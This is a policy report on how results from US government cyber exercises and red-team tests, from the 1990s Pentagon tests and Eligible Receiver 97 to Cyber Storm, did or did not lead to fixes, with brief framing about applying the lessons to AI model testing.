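# What past government cyber exercises suggest about using AI red-team results in policy

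## What exercises and red-team tests measure, and how a result reaches policy

A government cyber exercise is a rehearsal or controlled attack that a state uses to learn how its networks, equipment or officials would fare against a real attacker. The red team has permission to act as an adversary to find weaknesses, while the blue team defends. Both names come from military war games, according to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Computer security specialists adopted them, and people who test artificial intelligence (AI) models later borrowed the term "red-teaming" from computer security.

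Since the 1990s, government cyber exercises and red-team tests have repeatedly found serious weaknesses. Officials addressed some within days, others only after a real attack, and some not at all. Whether they act depends only partly on how serious the finding is. It also depends heavily on what the test was able to show and on whether the result reaches someone who can order a repair and pay for it. Secrecy can keep the result from reaching that person.

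### Kinds of test

In *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, a handbook for US federal agencies, Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) use "test" for systems and "exercise" for plans and the people who carry them out. A test has a measurable result. For example, testers cut the power to a server and see whether the backup starts. An exercise is a simulated emergency. They acknowledge that many people use the terms interchangeably, and most governments do. The distinction still matters for policy because a failed test calls for work on a machine, while a failed exercise calls for a better plan, more training or a clearer chain of command.

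In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an emergency and officials discuss who would do what, without touching a live system. This tests the people and their plan. The UK Government's *Government Cyber Security Policy*, which requires departments to rehearse their incident plans at least once a year, says that an exercise should test the response to an incident and not the resilience of a particular system. British practice also separates levels of decision-making, with gold for boards and strategy, silver for managers, and bronze for operational staff. A gold-level tabletop can reveal that ministers do not know who may disconnect a network, but it gives no evidence of whether the network would have withstood the incident.

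In a functional exercise, staff perform their duties in a simulated setting, sending notifications and setting up equipment. *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), groups this format with drills and full-scale exercises as "operations-based" because participants react to the scenario instead of describing how they would react.

In a no-notice exercise, such as the Pentagon's Eligible Receiver 97, the defenders get no warning. The closest term in the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is covert testing, in which the IT staff do not know about the test but senior management has approved it. Some organisations also appoint a trusted third party who can stop the defenders from launching a full response to the test. Covert testing examines both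 the network and the alertness of the people watching it on an ordinary day. NIST considers it a better guide to everyday security than a test the staff expect, but also slower, more expensive and riskier. Covert testers usually get in through the most basic weakness they can find and then show how much damage an intruder could do, without trying to list every flaw. A no-notice exercise is therefore more useful for alarming leaders than for producing a list of repairs.

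In a live-fire exercise, the blue teams know that the attack is coming. They defend working systems while a red team attacks in real time, according to *Locked Shields 2026* (2026), on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform website. The best-known example is Locked Shields, which NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has run since 2010. The CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition involved more than 4,000 people from 41 nations. Sixteen teams had two days to protect the simulated power grids, 5G networks and satellite systems of Berylia, a fictional country, against about 8,000 attacks. They also had to handle questions of international law and public communication. The exercise tests the defenders' skill under pressure, so a breach of Berylia's power grid is weak evidence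 about the security of any real grid.

A penetration test targets a network or a product, such as a single application or a voting machine. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* collects seven official definitions, most of which describe assessors trying to defeat a system's security features, typically under agreed constraints. Of all these formats, it comes closest to producing a list of things to fix. Testers have a few weeks and avoid methods that might crash the system, while, as NIST points out, a malicious attacker can take as long as necessary and is willing to use those methods. A failed break-in is therefore only mild evidence that the system is safe, though a successful one is strong evidence of a weakness.

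Governments now also test AI models. CSET reports that testers often use "red-teaming" for both capability tests and safeguard tests. An AI capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. The result depends on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and computing that testers spend to bring out the model's full ability. A safeguard test measures whether the model's protections stop it from giving dangerous help. CSET suggests that anyone testing the protections should also run a version of the model without them. Without that comparison, testers can't tell whether a protected model failed to write an attack program because the protection worked or because the model could not have written it anyway.

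Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. It depends on the user's skill and, in a cyberattack, on the network under attack, so testing the model alone cannot determine it.

Capability results and safeguard failures call for different responses. Officials may respond to a high score on a capability test by limiting who gets the model or by hardening the networks it could attack, because the score is not a defect that an engineer can patch. A safeguard failure is a defect in the product, but it cannot always be fixed. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, observe that a small change to the code often removes a conventional security flaw, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. They add that ordinary computing also has a few flaws that cannot be fixed, among them Spectre, a class of weaknesses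 in modern processors.

### From finding to policy

CSET writes, "Red-teaming does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it." Other people have to take the further steps that improve security. After a finding is reported, it needs a named owner, who then needs the authority and money to fix the problem. The fix then has to be retested.

The finding is what the testers showed, under the conditions in which they showed it. They record it in an after-action report, which describes what an exercise revealed and what should change. The American template, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2023), puts each problem and its root cause in the analysis and the remedy in a separate improvement plan. This keeps arguments about cost out of the diagnosis, but an official who receives only the analysis learns of a gap without learning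 how anyone proposes to fix it.

A corrective action is a specific fix with a named owner. British policy requires departments to document their lessons, share them with the appropriate senior leaders and act on them. It only advises them, using the word "should", to pass lessons to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which coordinates responses across departments. Departments are therefore not required to send the Centre even those lessons that apply to the whole of government.

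Owners need authority over the thing they are to fix, and a budget. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has learned this from decades of stubborn problems well beyond computing. GAO's *High Risk List* sets five criteria for declaring such a problem solved:

- commitment from the top leadership
- the people and resources to do the work
- an action plan that covers root causes and solutions
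- monitoring, with independent validation that the measures work
- demonstrated progress

GAO (2025) testified to Congress that the progress it had seen had typically involved congressional action or oversight and commitment from agency leaders. Some fixes are not within any agency's power to make. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) lists 277 open matters awaiting congressional action. Bills introduced in the last two Congresses would have fully or partly addressed 103 of them if passed.

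The fix may be a patch to one machine or a rule for every machine of its kind. A result has reached policy when someone with authority beyond the tested system changes a rule, a budget or an organisation because of it. The last step is a retest to check whether the fix worked. Without one, a finding counts as "closed" because the person responsible for closing it says so, which is presumably why GAO asks for independent validation.

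An accurate red-team finding can fail to change practice if the person assigned to fix the problem lacks the necessary authority and money. In a hypothetical case, a ministry's red team phones the help desk, poses as a contractor who has forgotten a password, and gets into the payroll network by the afternoon. The report describes this accurately, and the minister reads it. The ministry makes its head of IT security responsible for a simple corrective action: before resetting a password, the help desk must call the contractor back on a known number. But an outside firm runs the help desk under a contract that the finance department signed and that has three years left, and the firm wants more money for the extra calls. The head of IT security is willing to make the change but can neither alter the contract nor pay the firm, so the action is still listed as "open" every quarter.

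An outsider who sees only the original report and a second break-in a year later cannot tell which step failed. For example, nobody at the ministry may have read the report, or the ministry may have made the repair badly and never retested it. To find out, the outsider would need the improvement plan, the budget and the retest results, which governments publish less readily than they announce exercises.

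### Forms of restriction

If the ministry had also made its report secret, the firm at the help desk might never have heard of the flaw. There is good reason for secrecy, because a description of a weakness can help attackers until somebody fixes it. But restrictions vary considerably in whom they exclude and for how long.

Classification is the strictest restriction on disclosure. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the American rules, and *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the National Archives, confirms that they still apply. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, Secret if it could be expected to cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage. An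 official with the authority to classify must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must also be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control, and it must fall into a listed category. One category covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security, which easily includes a red-team report on a military network. The same levels apply to the classified benchmarking of AI models that the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ordered in June 2026.

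Several provisions of the 2009 White House order limit secrecy. When there is significant doubt, officials must leave information unclassified or choose the lower level of classification. They must set a date or event for declassification, normally within ten years and, for most material, within 25 at most. They may not classify information to hide inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. That ban is hard to apply to red-team results, because a dangerous weakness is often also an embarrassing mistake. People with authorised access may challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel. Members of the public can request a declassification review, but they must first know that there is material to request. The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if combining them reveals something new, so a table of flaws across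 twenty agencies could be secret even though each agency's own entry is not.

Controlled Unclassified Information, or CUI, is unclassified material that needs protection but does not require a security clearance. Older reports carry labels such as "For Official Use Only" or "Sensitive but Unclassified". Agencies applied these without a common standard until the CUI programme began in 2010, as GovConWire's *ISOO CUI Registry vs. DOD CUI Registry* explains. The National Archives' *CUI Category* page for information system vulnerabilities lists a separate marking for them, CUI//ISVI. In a notice of 2 September 2026, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that all CUI must carry a date or event on which control ends, and that they need a procedure for challenges.

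Commercial confidentiality protects companies, and it matters most when a government tests a product it does not own, as with nearly every advanced AI model. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, an agency may withhold confidential commercial information it obtained from a company. The Justice Department's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains how a 2019 judgment widened that protection. Before the ruling, agencies in many cases had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Now it is enough that the company customarily keeps the information private and supplied it under an assurance of privacy, and the Court left open whether that assurance is always necessary. The exemption covers information obtained from a company, so it seems less certain to protect a government tester's own findings than the technical details the company supplied, and a report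 is likely to contain both.

The remaining form is a public summary with a private annex. If classified material makes up only a small part of a document, the 2009 order tells officials to put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable. California's SB 53 has a related arrangement for AI companies. Large developers must publish a yearly account of how they manage catastrophic risks, but may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A legislature can follow up on a public summary without seeing the method of attack if the summary gives the kind of system, the severity, the responsible body and the deadline, but not if it records only that an exercise took place and that participants learned valuable lessons.

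### Four outcomes

What happened after a test falls under one of four headings:

- Acted on directly: somebody with authority changed a system, rule, budget or organisation because of the test, before a real incident forced the change.
- Acted on after a real incident: the test had shown the weakness, but the change came only once an attack or failure had shown it again.
- Partly acted on: officials completed some corrective actions and left others, or repaired the system under test and left the same flaw elsewhere.
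- Ignored: the public record contains no sign of a response.

GAO already counts partially addressed recommendations as a separate category. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) reports on 2,148 recommendations and matters for Congress from its reviews of duplication and cost in federal programmes. By March 2026, agencies and Congress had fully addressed about 72 per cent of them and partially addressed another 5 per cent. These are audit recommendations about waste, which GAO tracks year after year, so the figures don't show how often red-team findings are acted on.

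Sorting real cases takes some judgement. A reform that followed a test may have had other causes, so a directive, budget request or testimony that cites the result is better evidence. "Ignored" is the least certain of the four verdicts, because a classified repair looks the same in the public record as no repair. Officials also sometimes read a finding, consider what a repair would require, and accept the risk. If they took some lesser precaution, such as closer monitoring, the case counts as "partly acted on". If they only recorded the decision, the weakness is as open as before and "ignored" is the closest verdict, though it is a harsh word for a choice that may have been reasonable.

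## 1992 to 1998: Pentagon tests of its own networks

In 1992 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides computing and communications services to the US military, began attacking the military's own computers over the internet to test how well they were protected. According to GAO's report to Congress, *Information Security* (1996), DISA had by then made about 38,000 attempts, 65 per cent of which succeeded. The organisations under attack detected about 4 per cent of the successful break-ins and reported about 27 per cent of those they detected.

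| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by DISA | about 38,000 | – | 100% |
| Successful break-ins | about 24,700 | 65% | 65% |
| Break-ins the target detected | 988 | 4% | 2.6% |
| Break-ins the target reported to DISA | 267 | 27% | 0.7% |

The testers used only techniques publicly available on the internet and targeted weaknesses that DISA had already described in alerts to the armed services, so the tests largely measured whether sites had acted on old warnings. Pentagon officials told GAO that three methods accounted for most successful attacks on their systems. Attackers could hide commands in a message to Sendmail, a common email program that would run them with full control of the machine. They could also use a computer to guess passwords, or install a "sniffer", a program that copied the first 125 keystrokes of a connection,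 including user names and passwords.

DISA tested a site only when the site asked. By March 1996 testers had examined less than 1 per cent of the thousands of defence systems worldwide, and had examined some of those several times. The 65 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the average military network. A commander who requested a test may have run a better network than most, or may have known something was wrong with it. Staff who recognised a test their own site had requested may also have seen little point in reporting it.

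After a test, DISA briefed the site's staff in detail and typically worked out a plan with them to strengthen the site's defences. No Pentagon policy required the site to carry out the plan, or required sites to undergo tests, report attacks or assess the damage. Of 24 people GAO interviewed about managing and securing systems at four installations, 16 lacked the time, experience or training to do the job properly. In an Air Force survey, 325 of 709 administrators did not know the procedure for reporting a weakness or an incident, which helps to explain why so few detected break-ins were reported to DISA. The Navy's new response centre had asked for 30 posts and received three.

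The Pentagon agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations. GAO later recorded four as implemented, chiefly because of an August 1997 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that required the services to report incidents, assess risks, correct weaknesses and assess damage. GAO closed the other two as not implemented. One would have given every installation a security officer with enough time and training, but trained staff were leaving for better-paid private jobs, and the Pentagon had no career track to keep them. The other was for the Pentagon to ensure that its incident response teams could handle the expected threat. The Pentagon completed an evaluation in May 1999 without establishing that they could. It therefore acted partly on the DISA tests, writing the missing rules without finding all the people needed to carry them out.

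### From 559 reports to 250,000 attacks

The public learned of the test results mainly through an estimate of how many real attacks occurred. Military installations officially reported 559 attacks in 1995, up from 53 in 1992, and DISA estimated that the true figure for 1995 might be as high as 250,000. The reasoning behind such an estimate is that if defenders report only a small share of test attacks, they probably report a similarly small share of real ones, so the analyst multiplies the number of reports to account for the rest. But the multiplier implied by the test results is too small to get from 559 to 250,000.

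GAO's statement that about 1 in 150 successful test attacks drew an active response does not match its own counts. The 267 reports amount to 1 in 93 successful attacks and 1 in 142 attempts, so GAO appears to have rounded the share of all attempts and added the word "successful" by mistake. Multiplying the 559 real reports by 150 gives 83,850 attacks, a third of the published estimate. If the 559 were all successful break-ins, the 1 in 93 ratio would imply about 52,000 break-ins. At a 65 per cent success rate, that means about 80,000 attempts, still far below the published estimate.

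The abstract of the same GAO report gives another ratio, one report for every 500 attacks, which would turn 559 reports into 279,500 attacks. George Smith, a critic of official claims about cyber war, traced the estimate of 250,000 attacks in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, autumn 1998). A Pentagon spokesman had acknowledged that DISA received about 500 reports in 1995. DISA believed that these were 0.2 per cent of the total, so it multiplied by 500 to get 250,000. Smith's account of the spokesman's explanation gives no source for the 0.2 per cent. In DISA's own tests, 0.7 per cent of attacks were reported.

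Simple arithmetic was enough to find the discrepancy, and at least one reader noticed it within weeks. In June 1996 someone at the firm Secure Computing worked through the figures in a mailing-list reply, *Re: CIA Fears UmpTeen InfoNukes* (1996), and could not account for the "extra factor of 3". The writer also complained that the press had reported an estimated upper bound as a hard number.

It was also unclear what counted as an attack. On the day the report came out, GAO official Jack Brock testified to senators that some attacks were only attempts to gather information and that others came from curious people. One Air Force base, Wright-Patterson, received 3,000 to 4,000 attempts to access information from abroad every month. At that rate, about six bases alone would have received 250,000 a year. Smith reports that Kevin Ziese, a computer scientist who had led an investigation of real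 break-ins for the Air Force, called the estimate bogus. He believed that it included users' mistakes and harmless enquiries made with "finger", a command that looks up a person's name and contact details.

Press and government accounts soon dropped the caveats. The Associated Press multiplied the 250,000 by the success rate of DISA's professional testers and reported that hackers "infiltrate Pentagon computers more than 160,000 times a year". GAO's own summary of Brock's testimony refers to attacks on 250,000 "computer systems" instead of 250,000 attacks. Two years later, at a Senate hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Attack* (1998), Director of Central Intelligence George Tenet presented the 250,000 figure as a finding and said all 38,000 tests took place in 1995.

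The count of official reports was no better as a measure of danger. It rose from 5,844 in 1998 to 18,433 in the first ten months of 1999, according to Route Fifty's *Info attacks on Defense systems rise, DISA says* (1999). DISA's director attributed part of the increase to improved detection, which would raise the count even if the danger had not grown.

### Eligible Receiver 97

DISA had tested sites one at a time, so its results could not show what would happen to a military operation if many networks failed together, or who would take charge. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had explored those questions for the Pentagon in the first half of 1995 in a series of exercises called "The Day After". Senior officials and executives from telecommunications and computing companies discussed an imaginary conflict in the year 2000 in which an enemy wrecked trains, corrupted bank accounts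 and cut off telephones. According to GAO, they found that the country had no adequate way to tell such an attack from an accident.

In Eligible Receiver 97, the military faced the same problem without warning. The exercise ran from 9 to 13 June 1997, according to the Department of Defense's declassified slides, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*. It belonged to a series in which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff tests planning and crisis response, and it was the first large one to deal with an attack on information systems. Five military commands took part, along with the State and Justice Departments, the CIA and the FBI.

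The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the red team. The agency intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect the government's own, and it now also has a role in classified tests of AI models. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) explains that the team's members played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policy towards those countries. Martelle wrote for the National Security Archive, a non-governmental group at George Washington University that publishes declassified records.

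The NSA's director, Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, described the exercise's design at a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing in June 1998. The attackers obeyed the law, worked from public information and used publicly available tools. Minihan gave them "a couple of months". The exercise lasted five days, so most of that time must have gone to reconnaissance and preparation. The team's size is less certain. Minihan told the senators it was under 50, but wrote in his statement that fewer than 30 people could do such damage. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre spoke elsewhere of 30 to 35.

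Popular accounts often run together what the red team did and what it only pretended to do. The exercise had three parts:

| Part | Events | Live or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Power and telephones | Attacks on the control systems of power companies and on 911 emergency lines in nine places, from Detroit to the Hawaiian island of Oahu | Simulated, using weaknesses that planners had assessed |
| Military networks | Intrusions into many Defense Department computers. The team blocked services, changed and removed data, and interrupted email and telephones | Live |
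| Physical attacks | The hijacking of a ship, the *MV National Pride*, and attacks on two satellite tracking sites, in Guam and Hawaii, with four civilian hostages | Scripted |

It is unclear whether role-players actually boarded a ship or the hijacking existed only in briefings. Martelle describes a "real-world" hijacking at sea by people playing North Korean special forces, but according to the same article's guide to the documents, the events on the slides are entirely fictional. Minihan also mentioned that the scenario included the kidnapping of a systems administrator. He compared this to losing a military code clerk, because an administrator knows how the whole network fits together.

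The live part of the exercise is strong evidence that the military's networks were weak. The team's priority targets included the National Military Command Center, the Pacific, Space, Transportation and Special Operations Commands, and the Defense Logistics Agency. The Department of Defense slides confirm that the team broke into "many computer systems" but don't identify which of these targets it entered. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said in a video made after the exercise that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that "we only played about 30% of what we could have."

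The evidence about the power grid is much weaker, because nobody switched anything off. In a July 1998 speech quoted by Smith, Hamre said of the red team that "we made them prove that they knew how to do it". Officials accepted the proof but did not release it. The simulation could still test how the government would respond to a regional blackout, much as a tabletop exercise would. The slides record that national decision-making was too slow for the attacks, that no structure existed to coordinate the Pentagon's defence, and that the defenders could rarely detect an attack or work out who was behind it.

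Part of the trouble was that the attack was hard to recognise. Minihan told the senators that the early events resembled terrorism or mechanical breakdowns, and that the role of computers became clear only well into the exercise. Major General Byron of the Marine Corps, an observer, noted that it was hard to tell a crime from a directed attack, and so to decide whether the police or the military should respond. Byron also criticised the exercise's design for limiting the role of the Joint Staff's planning officer.

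### Solar Sunrise and the joint task force

The findings first reached the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, which was already studying the security of power, banking, telephones and other services. According to Martelle, officials briefed the writers of the commission's report on the exercise. The commission reported in the autumn of 1997, and in May 1998 President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, which set a national policy for protecting those services. The red-team exercise thus contributed to a presidential order, but it was one influence among several. Tenet credited the directive's momentum to the commission's report and to a separate intelligence estimate of foreign threats.

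In February 1998, real attackers broke into the Pentagon's networks. The military code-named the intrusions Solar Sunrise, and the Department of Defense slides date them from the 1st to the 26th. The attackers targeted domain name servers, which translate names into network addresses, through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. Each time, they probed a server for the flaw, used it to get in, planted a program to collect data, and came back later for the data. They obtained many passwords this way.

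The networks were unclassified, but the military depended on them for transport, pay, medical staff and official email. The military was also preparing for possible hostilities with Iraq, and some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, so officials could not rule out an Iraqi operation. The intruders had passed through many computers, including some at universities and air bases, so investigators needed search warrants in several places. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. In March the Israeli police arrested a hacker known as "The Analyzer", who, according to Tenet, had directed the boys.

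For the military, this amounted to an unplanned retest. According to the slides, Solar Sunrise "confirmed" the findings of Eligible Receiver. The legal questions remained unresolved, there was still no effective warning system, and the Pentagon still could not organise a quick response or identify who was attacking it. The slides also list the need for a standing response team, which does not appear among the observations from the exercise.

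In December 1998, the Pentagon created the Joint Task Force – Computer Network Defense, its first joint cyber command. Its commander, John Campbell, reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. He had previously led a cell within the Joint Staff that handled major incidents. The Pentagon also introduced Information Conditions, or INFOCONs, a scale of alert levels for networks modelled on the armed forces' DEFCON scale. Martelle writes that the exercise "accelerated" plans for the scale, so the plans predated the exercise.

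Martelle also writes that Eligible Receiver "led directly" to what became US Cyber Command. The lineage is sound. The task force changed its name and duties twice, and Cyber Command eventually absorbed it along with several other units, then became a full combatant command in 2018. "Directly" is harder to defend. The real intrusions of Solar Sunrise came eight months after the exercise, and the task force was created ten months after that. Martelle's own account cites both events as proof that the old arrangement could not cope with a fast-moving crisis. GAO attributes the task force partly to its own 1996 report on the DISA tests.

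People at the time expected that only a real event would persuade the doubters. Peter Neumann, a computer security expert, had told the Senate committee that it might take "a Chernobyl-scale event" to raise awareness enough. Solar Sunrise was far less serious. By the Pentagon's own assessment, the intruders did not exploit systems or data in a damaging way.

In March and April 1994, two hackers entered the Air Force's Rome Laboratory in New York more than 150 times. The Air Force did not notice for at least three days. The hackers controlled the laboratory's support systems for several days and copied research on the orders that commanders send to pilots in wartime. The clean-up cost over $500,000. This earlier breach was arguably worse than Solar Sunrise. It led the Air Force to develop new tools for catching intruders, and Congress to ask for GAO's audit. It did not lead to a joint command,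 so a real attack was evidently not enough by itself to produce one.

The reaction may have been stronger in 1998 because officials had recently faced almost the same confusion in an exercise, and because the country was close to war. The public record doesn't show how much each factor contributed. The exercise had exposed the gap in coordination, but a later intrusion made filling it urgent, so the task force belongs under "acted on after a real incident". There is a stronger case that the alert levels resulted directly from the exercise.

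### The case against secret results

Neither event persuaded Smith. The Solar Sunrise intruders were teenagers, as one of the Rome hackers had been, and Smith attributed the uproar to the Pentagon's short memory. When Smith asked in June 1998 to discuss the two cases, a spokesperson replied that no top official dealing with the subject had held the same post in 1994.

In Issues in Science and Technology, Smith mainly objected that nobody outside the government could check what Eligible Receiver had shown. The Pentagon claimed that its red team could have taken down the power system, but it withheld the evidence, saying it was too sensitive. On the internet, by contrast, people published obscure software flaws as they found them, and others immediately tested and debated them. Smith wrote that readers should treat the Pentagon's claims with "a high degree of skepticism" until it became more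 open.

Smith thought the one part of the scenario that outsiders could examine was naive. The red team had assumed that an email announcing the failure of the 911 system would lead people to call 911 to check, and that their calls would overload it. Smith pointed out that most households would hear of a real failure from television, that many internet users already recognised hoaxes, and that a large share of the people who relied on 911 in the inner cities had no email. If he was right, outsiders had some reason to question the parts of the scenario they could not read.

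The second complaint was about motive. Smith observed that most people who understood the subject either worked for the government or sold computer security. A Defense Science Board report of January 1997 had recommended spending $580 million on private research into computer security, and one of its main authors was an executive at SAIC, which sold such services.

The same suspicion applies to the NSA, which ran the attack, judged the result and advised on the remedy. At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing, Minihan described network protection as "a growth area" in which the agency would invest. Both witnesses also discussed encryption, which was then the subject of a bitter dispute between the government and the software industry. Tenet wanted law enforcement to be able to recover encrypted data, and Minihan wanted to keep strong American encryption from hostile states.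 Because the NSA intercepts foreign communications, it had an interest in that dispute regardless of how secure the Pentagon's networks were.

Hamre replied in the *Forum* section of the journal's next issue (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999). He wrote that between January and mid-November 1998 the NSA had recorded about 3,855 attempts to break into the Pentagon's unclassified systems, not counting simple probes. More than a hundred had gained "root" access, or full control of a machine. Hamre took no comfort from the youth of the Solar Sunrise hackers, because officials could not quickly tell a prank from the opening of an Iraqi attack. He objected most strongly to the charge of self-interest. Industry councils, think tanks and academics had all called for better security, he argued, and it was not surprising that some of the experts worked for companies with defence contracts.

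A count of recorded attempts, with the serious ones listed separately, is far better evidence than an estimate made by multiplying 559 by an unexplained 500. On the power grid, Hamre referred Smith to the presidential commission's findings. But the commission's writers had been briefed on Eligible Receiver, so their report was not fully independent support for it. Hamre did not offer to let an outsider examine the red team's proof.

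Other readers were similarly divided. Michael Vatis, who ran the FBI-based centre for protecting infrastructure, argued that amateurs had already broken into sensitive systems and that the government would be irresponsible to wait until somebody more capable did. Rob Rosenberger, who ran a website debunking myths about computer viruses, agreed with Smith that officials should not "scare the money out of people".

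The objection is strongest for the simulated part of the exercise. Other evidence supported the findings about military networks. GAO had published the results of thousands of similar break-ins by DISA's testers, and the Solar Sunrise hackers, who had nothing to gain from the Pentagon's budget, got in through a well-known flaw. Neither is evidence of whether thirty people could black out a city. A reader in 1998 therefore had good grounds to believe the results of the live half of the exercise and to reserve judgement on the simulated half.

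Some members of Congress knew more than the public because Hamre briefed them in secret. At a 1999 hearing of the House Armed Services Committee, one member called these briefings among the most provocative in 13 years in Congress. Legislators who hear such a briefing can fund a remedy, but they seldom have the technical knowledge to find a mistake in the method and cannot show the material to an outside expert who does.

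Smith wanted such claims assessed by an independent group that had no financial ties to security firms, paid its staff enough to keep them from leaving for those firms, and had no power to classify its findings. This would have been hard to apply in full to a working method of attacking the power grid, because no sensible government would publish one. Reviewers with security clearances and no stake in the result could have examined the proof and published only their verdict. The DISA figures show how much a government can release safely, since they revealed no target's weaknesses but were detailed enough for a stranger on a mailing list to catch an error in them.

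### Declassification

Eligible Receiver stayed largely secret for two decades. The National Security Archive filed several Freedom of Information Act requests and received only a heavily redacted set of slides. Its researchers then noticed eight declassified documents on the exercise in the Pentagon's online reading room. By matching the case number against a log of requests, they found that the documents had been released to Michael Sare, the retired Navy captain who had led the red team.

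Sare and Abernethy had campaigned for years to have the records opened. Unlike most members of the public, Sare knew from the start which records to ask for. Abernethy hoped to use the exercise as a case study of the country's weaknesses, and complained to Martelle that "politics and agendas" had blocked most of their efforts. Campbell, the task force's first commander, obtained a redacted copy of the video after-action report. The Archive published the collection on 1 August 2018.

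The documents revealed the physical attacks, which earlier histories had missed, and the make-up of the defenders' crisis management team. Censors had blacked out all of General Byron's observations on tactical and strategic focus. The released slides on the power grid state that the attackers would have entered through industrial control systems, using public information. The slides do not include the proof that Hamre had described in 1998.

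## Since 2006: Cyber Storm and its repeated lessons

While the records of Eligible Receiver 97 were still secret, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began a series of national cyber exercises and published reports on them. The first, Cyber Storm I, ran from 6 to 10 February 2006. More than 110 agencies, companies and other organisations helped to plan or carry it out, according to a press release (DHS, 2006).

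DHS's *Cyber Storm Exercise Report* (2006) describes an exercise in which controllers at the Secret Service's headquarters in Washington sent players more than 700 scripted messages by email and telephone. Each message described part of an imaginary campaign by hackers opposed to globalisation. In one strand, a state's head of information security learned that hackers had broken into a medical database, that computers for welfare and licences were failing, and that six other states had similar problems. The players had to work out whom to tell and whether the incidents were connected. Observers compared the players' actions with what the planners had expected. The exercise ran mainly on a separate network, and nobody attacked a live system.

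The planners had decided in advance that the hackers would get in, so the exercise gave no evidence about whether a real medical database would have kept them out. DHS acknowledged in its *Cyber Storm II Final Report* (2009) that it had not designed the second scenario to test systems' technical security. Later AI tabletop exercises have the same limit.

The exercise was better evidence about coordination, because the players actually had to find and inform one another. The National Cyber Response Coordination Group, a committee of federal agencies, had too few technical experts to make sense of the reports it received, so it relied on US-CERT, the DHS team that handled computer emergencies. US-CERT was already struggling with the volume of email, and the extra work left it less able to pass information on, a problem that an organisation chart would not have revealed.

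It was harder to tell why coordination had failed. In Nextgov's *Cyber Storm finds weaknesses* (2006), Paul Kurtz, who led an association of security companies, blamed poor leadership. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains and certifies security staff, thought there were too few skilled people who trusted each other. These two problems would need different remedies, and the exercise could not show which explanation was right.

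### Eight lessons and 66 actions

DHS drew eight lessons from the exercise, but in its press release it made several of them sound like successes. Under "interagency coordination", for example, DHS said that sharing information had "enhanced overall coordination", while the full report called for further refining how the two main coordinating groups worked.

Officials then listed 66 activities to address the lessons. GAO checked their progress in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008). The table shows their status in June 2008, more than two years after the exercise. Its rows add up to 121 because many activities addressed several lessons.

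| Lesson: what needed improvement | Activities | Completed | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination groups of federal agencies | 32 | 24 | 75% |
| Contingency planning, risk assessment, and roles and responsibilities | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Connecting incidents in different industries | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| Access to information | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| Coordination of the response | 15 | 11 | 73% |
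| Public communication | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Processes, tools and technology | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| The exercise programme itself | 11 | 9 | 82% |

Counting each activity once, GAO confirmed that DHS had completed 42 of the 66. DHS reported one more as complete but could not provide enough evidence. Another 16 were ongoing, with no completion dates, and seven were planned.

DHS had made the most progress where it could act alone, such as improving its own exercises. Many of the unfinished activities needed help from others, including agreeing on procedures with industry, setting up secure communications with foreign partners, and writing policies for handling classified information.

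DHS told GAO that end dates did not apply to many of the remaining activities, because they were long-term work or depended on outsiders. GAO disagreed, because most were finite tasks, such as issuing guidance on public communication to the centres where companies in an industry share threat information, and because the department's own exercise rules required a time frame for every corrective action. GAO recommended that DHS finish the work before its next Cyber Storm, and the department agreed. GAO later recorded on its *Critical Infrastructure Protection* web page that DHS had shown that all 66 activities were complete by September 2010, just before Cyber Storm III.

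This follow-up was unusually thorough for a cyber exercise. Auditors examined revised procedures and evidence of new staff, and visited US-CERT to see changes to its network and technology. But completing an activity did not necessarily solve the problem behind it. For example, officials could finish "researching" secure mobile phones without anyone receiving one. The list also included holding meetings and requesting access to classified networks.

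### The second exercise

Symantec, a security company, took part in Cyber Storm I. Its regional manager, Tiffany Jones, told Nextgov that the important thing was not the results of that exercise "but the results of the next". Cyber Storm II took place in March 2008 and cost about $6.4 million, up from $3.7 million for the first. It involved 18 federal agencies, nine states, five countries and more than 40 companies.

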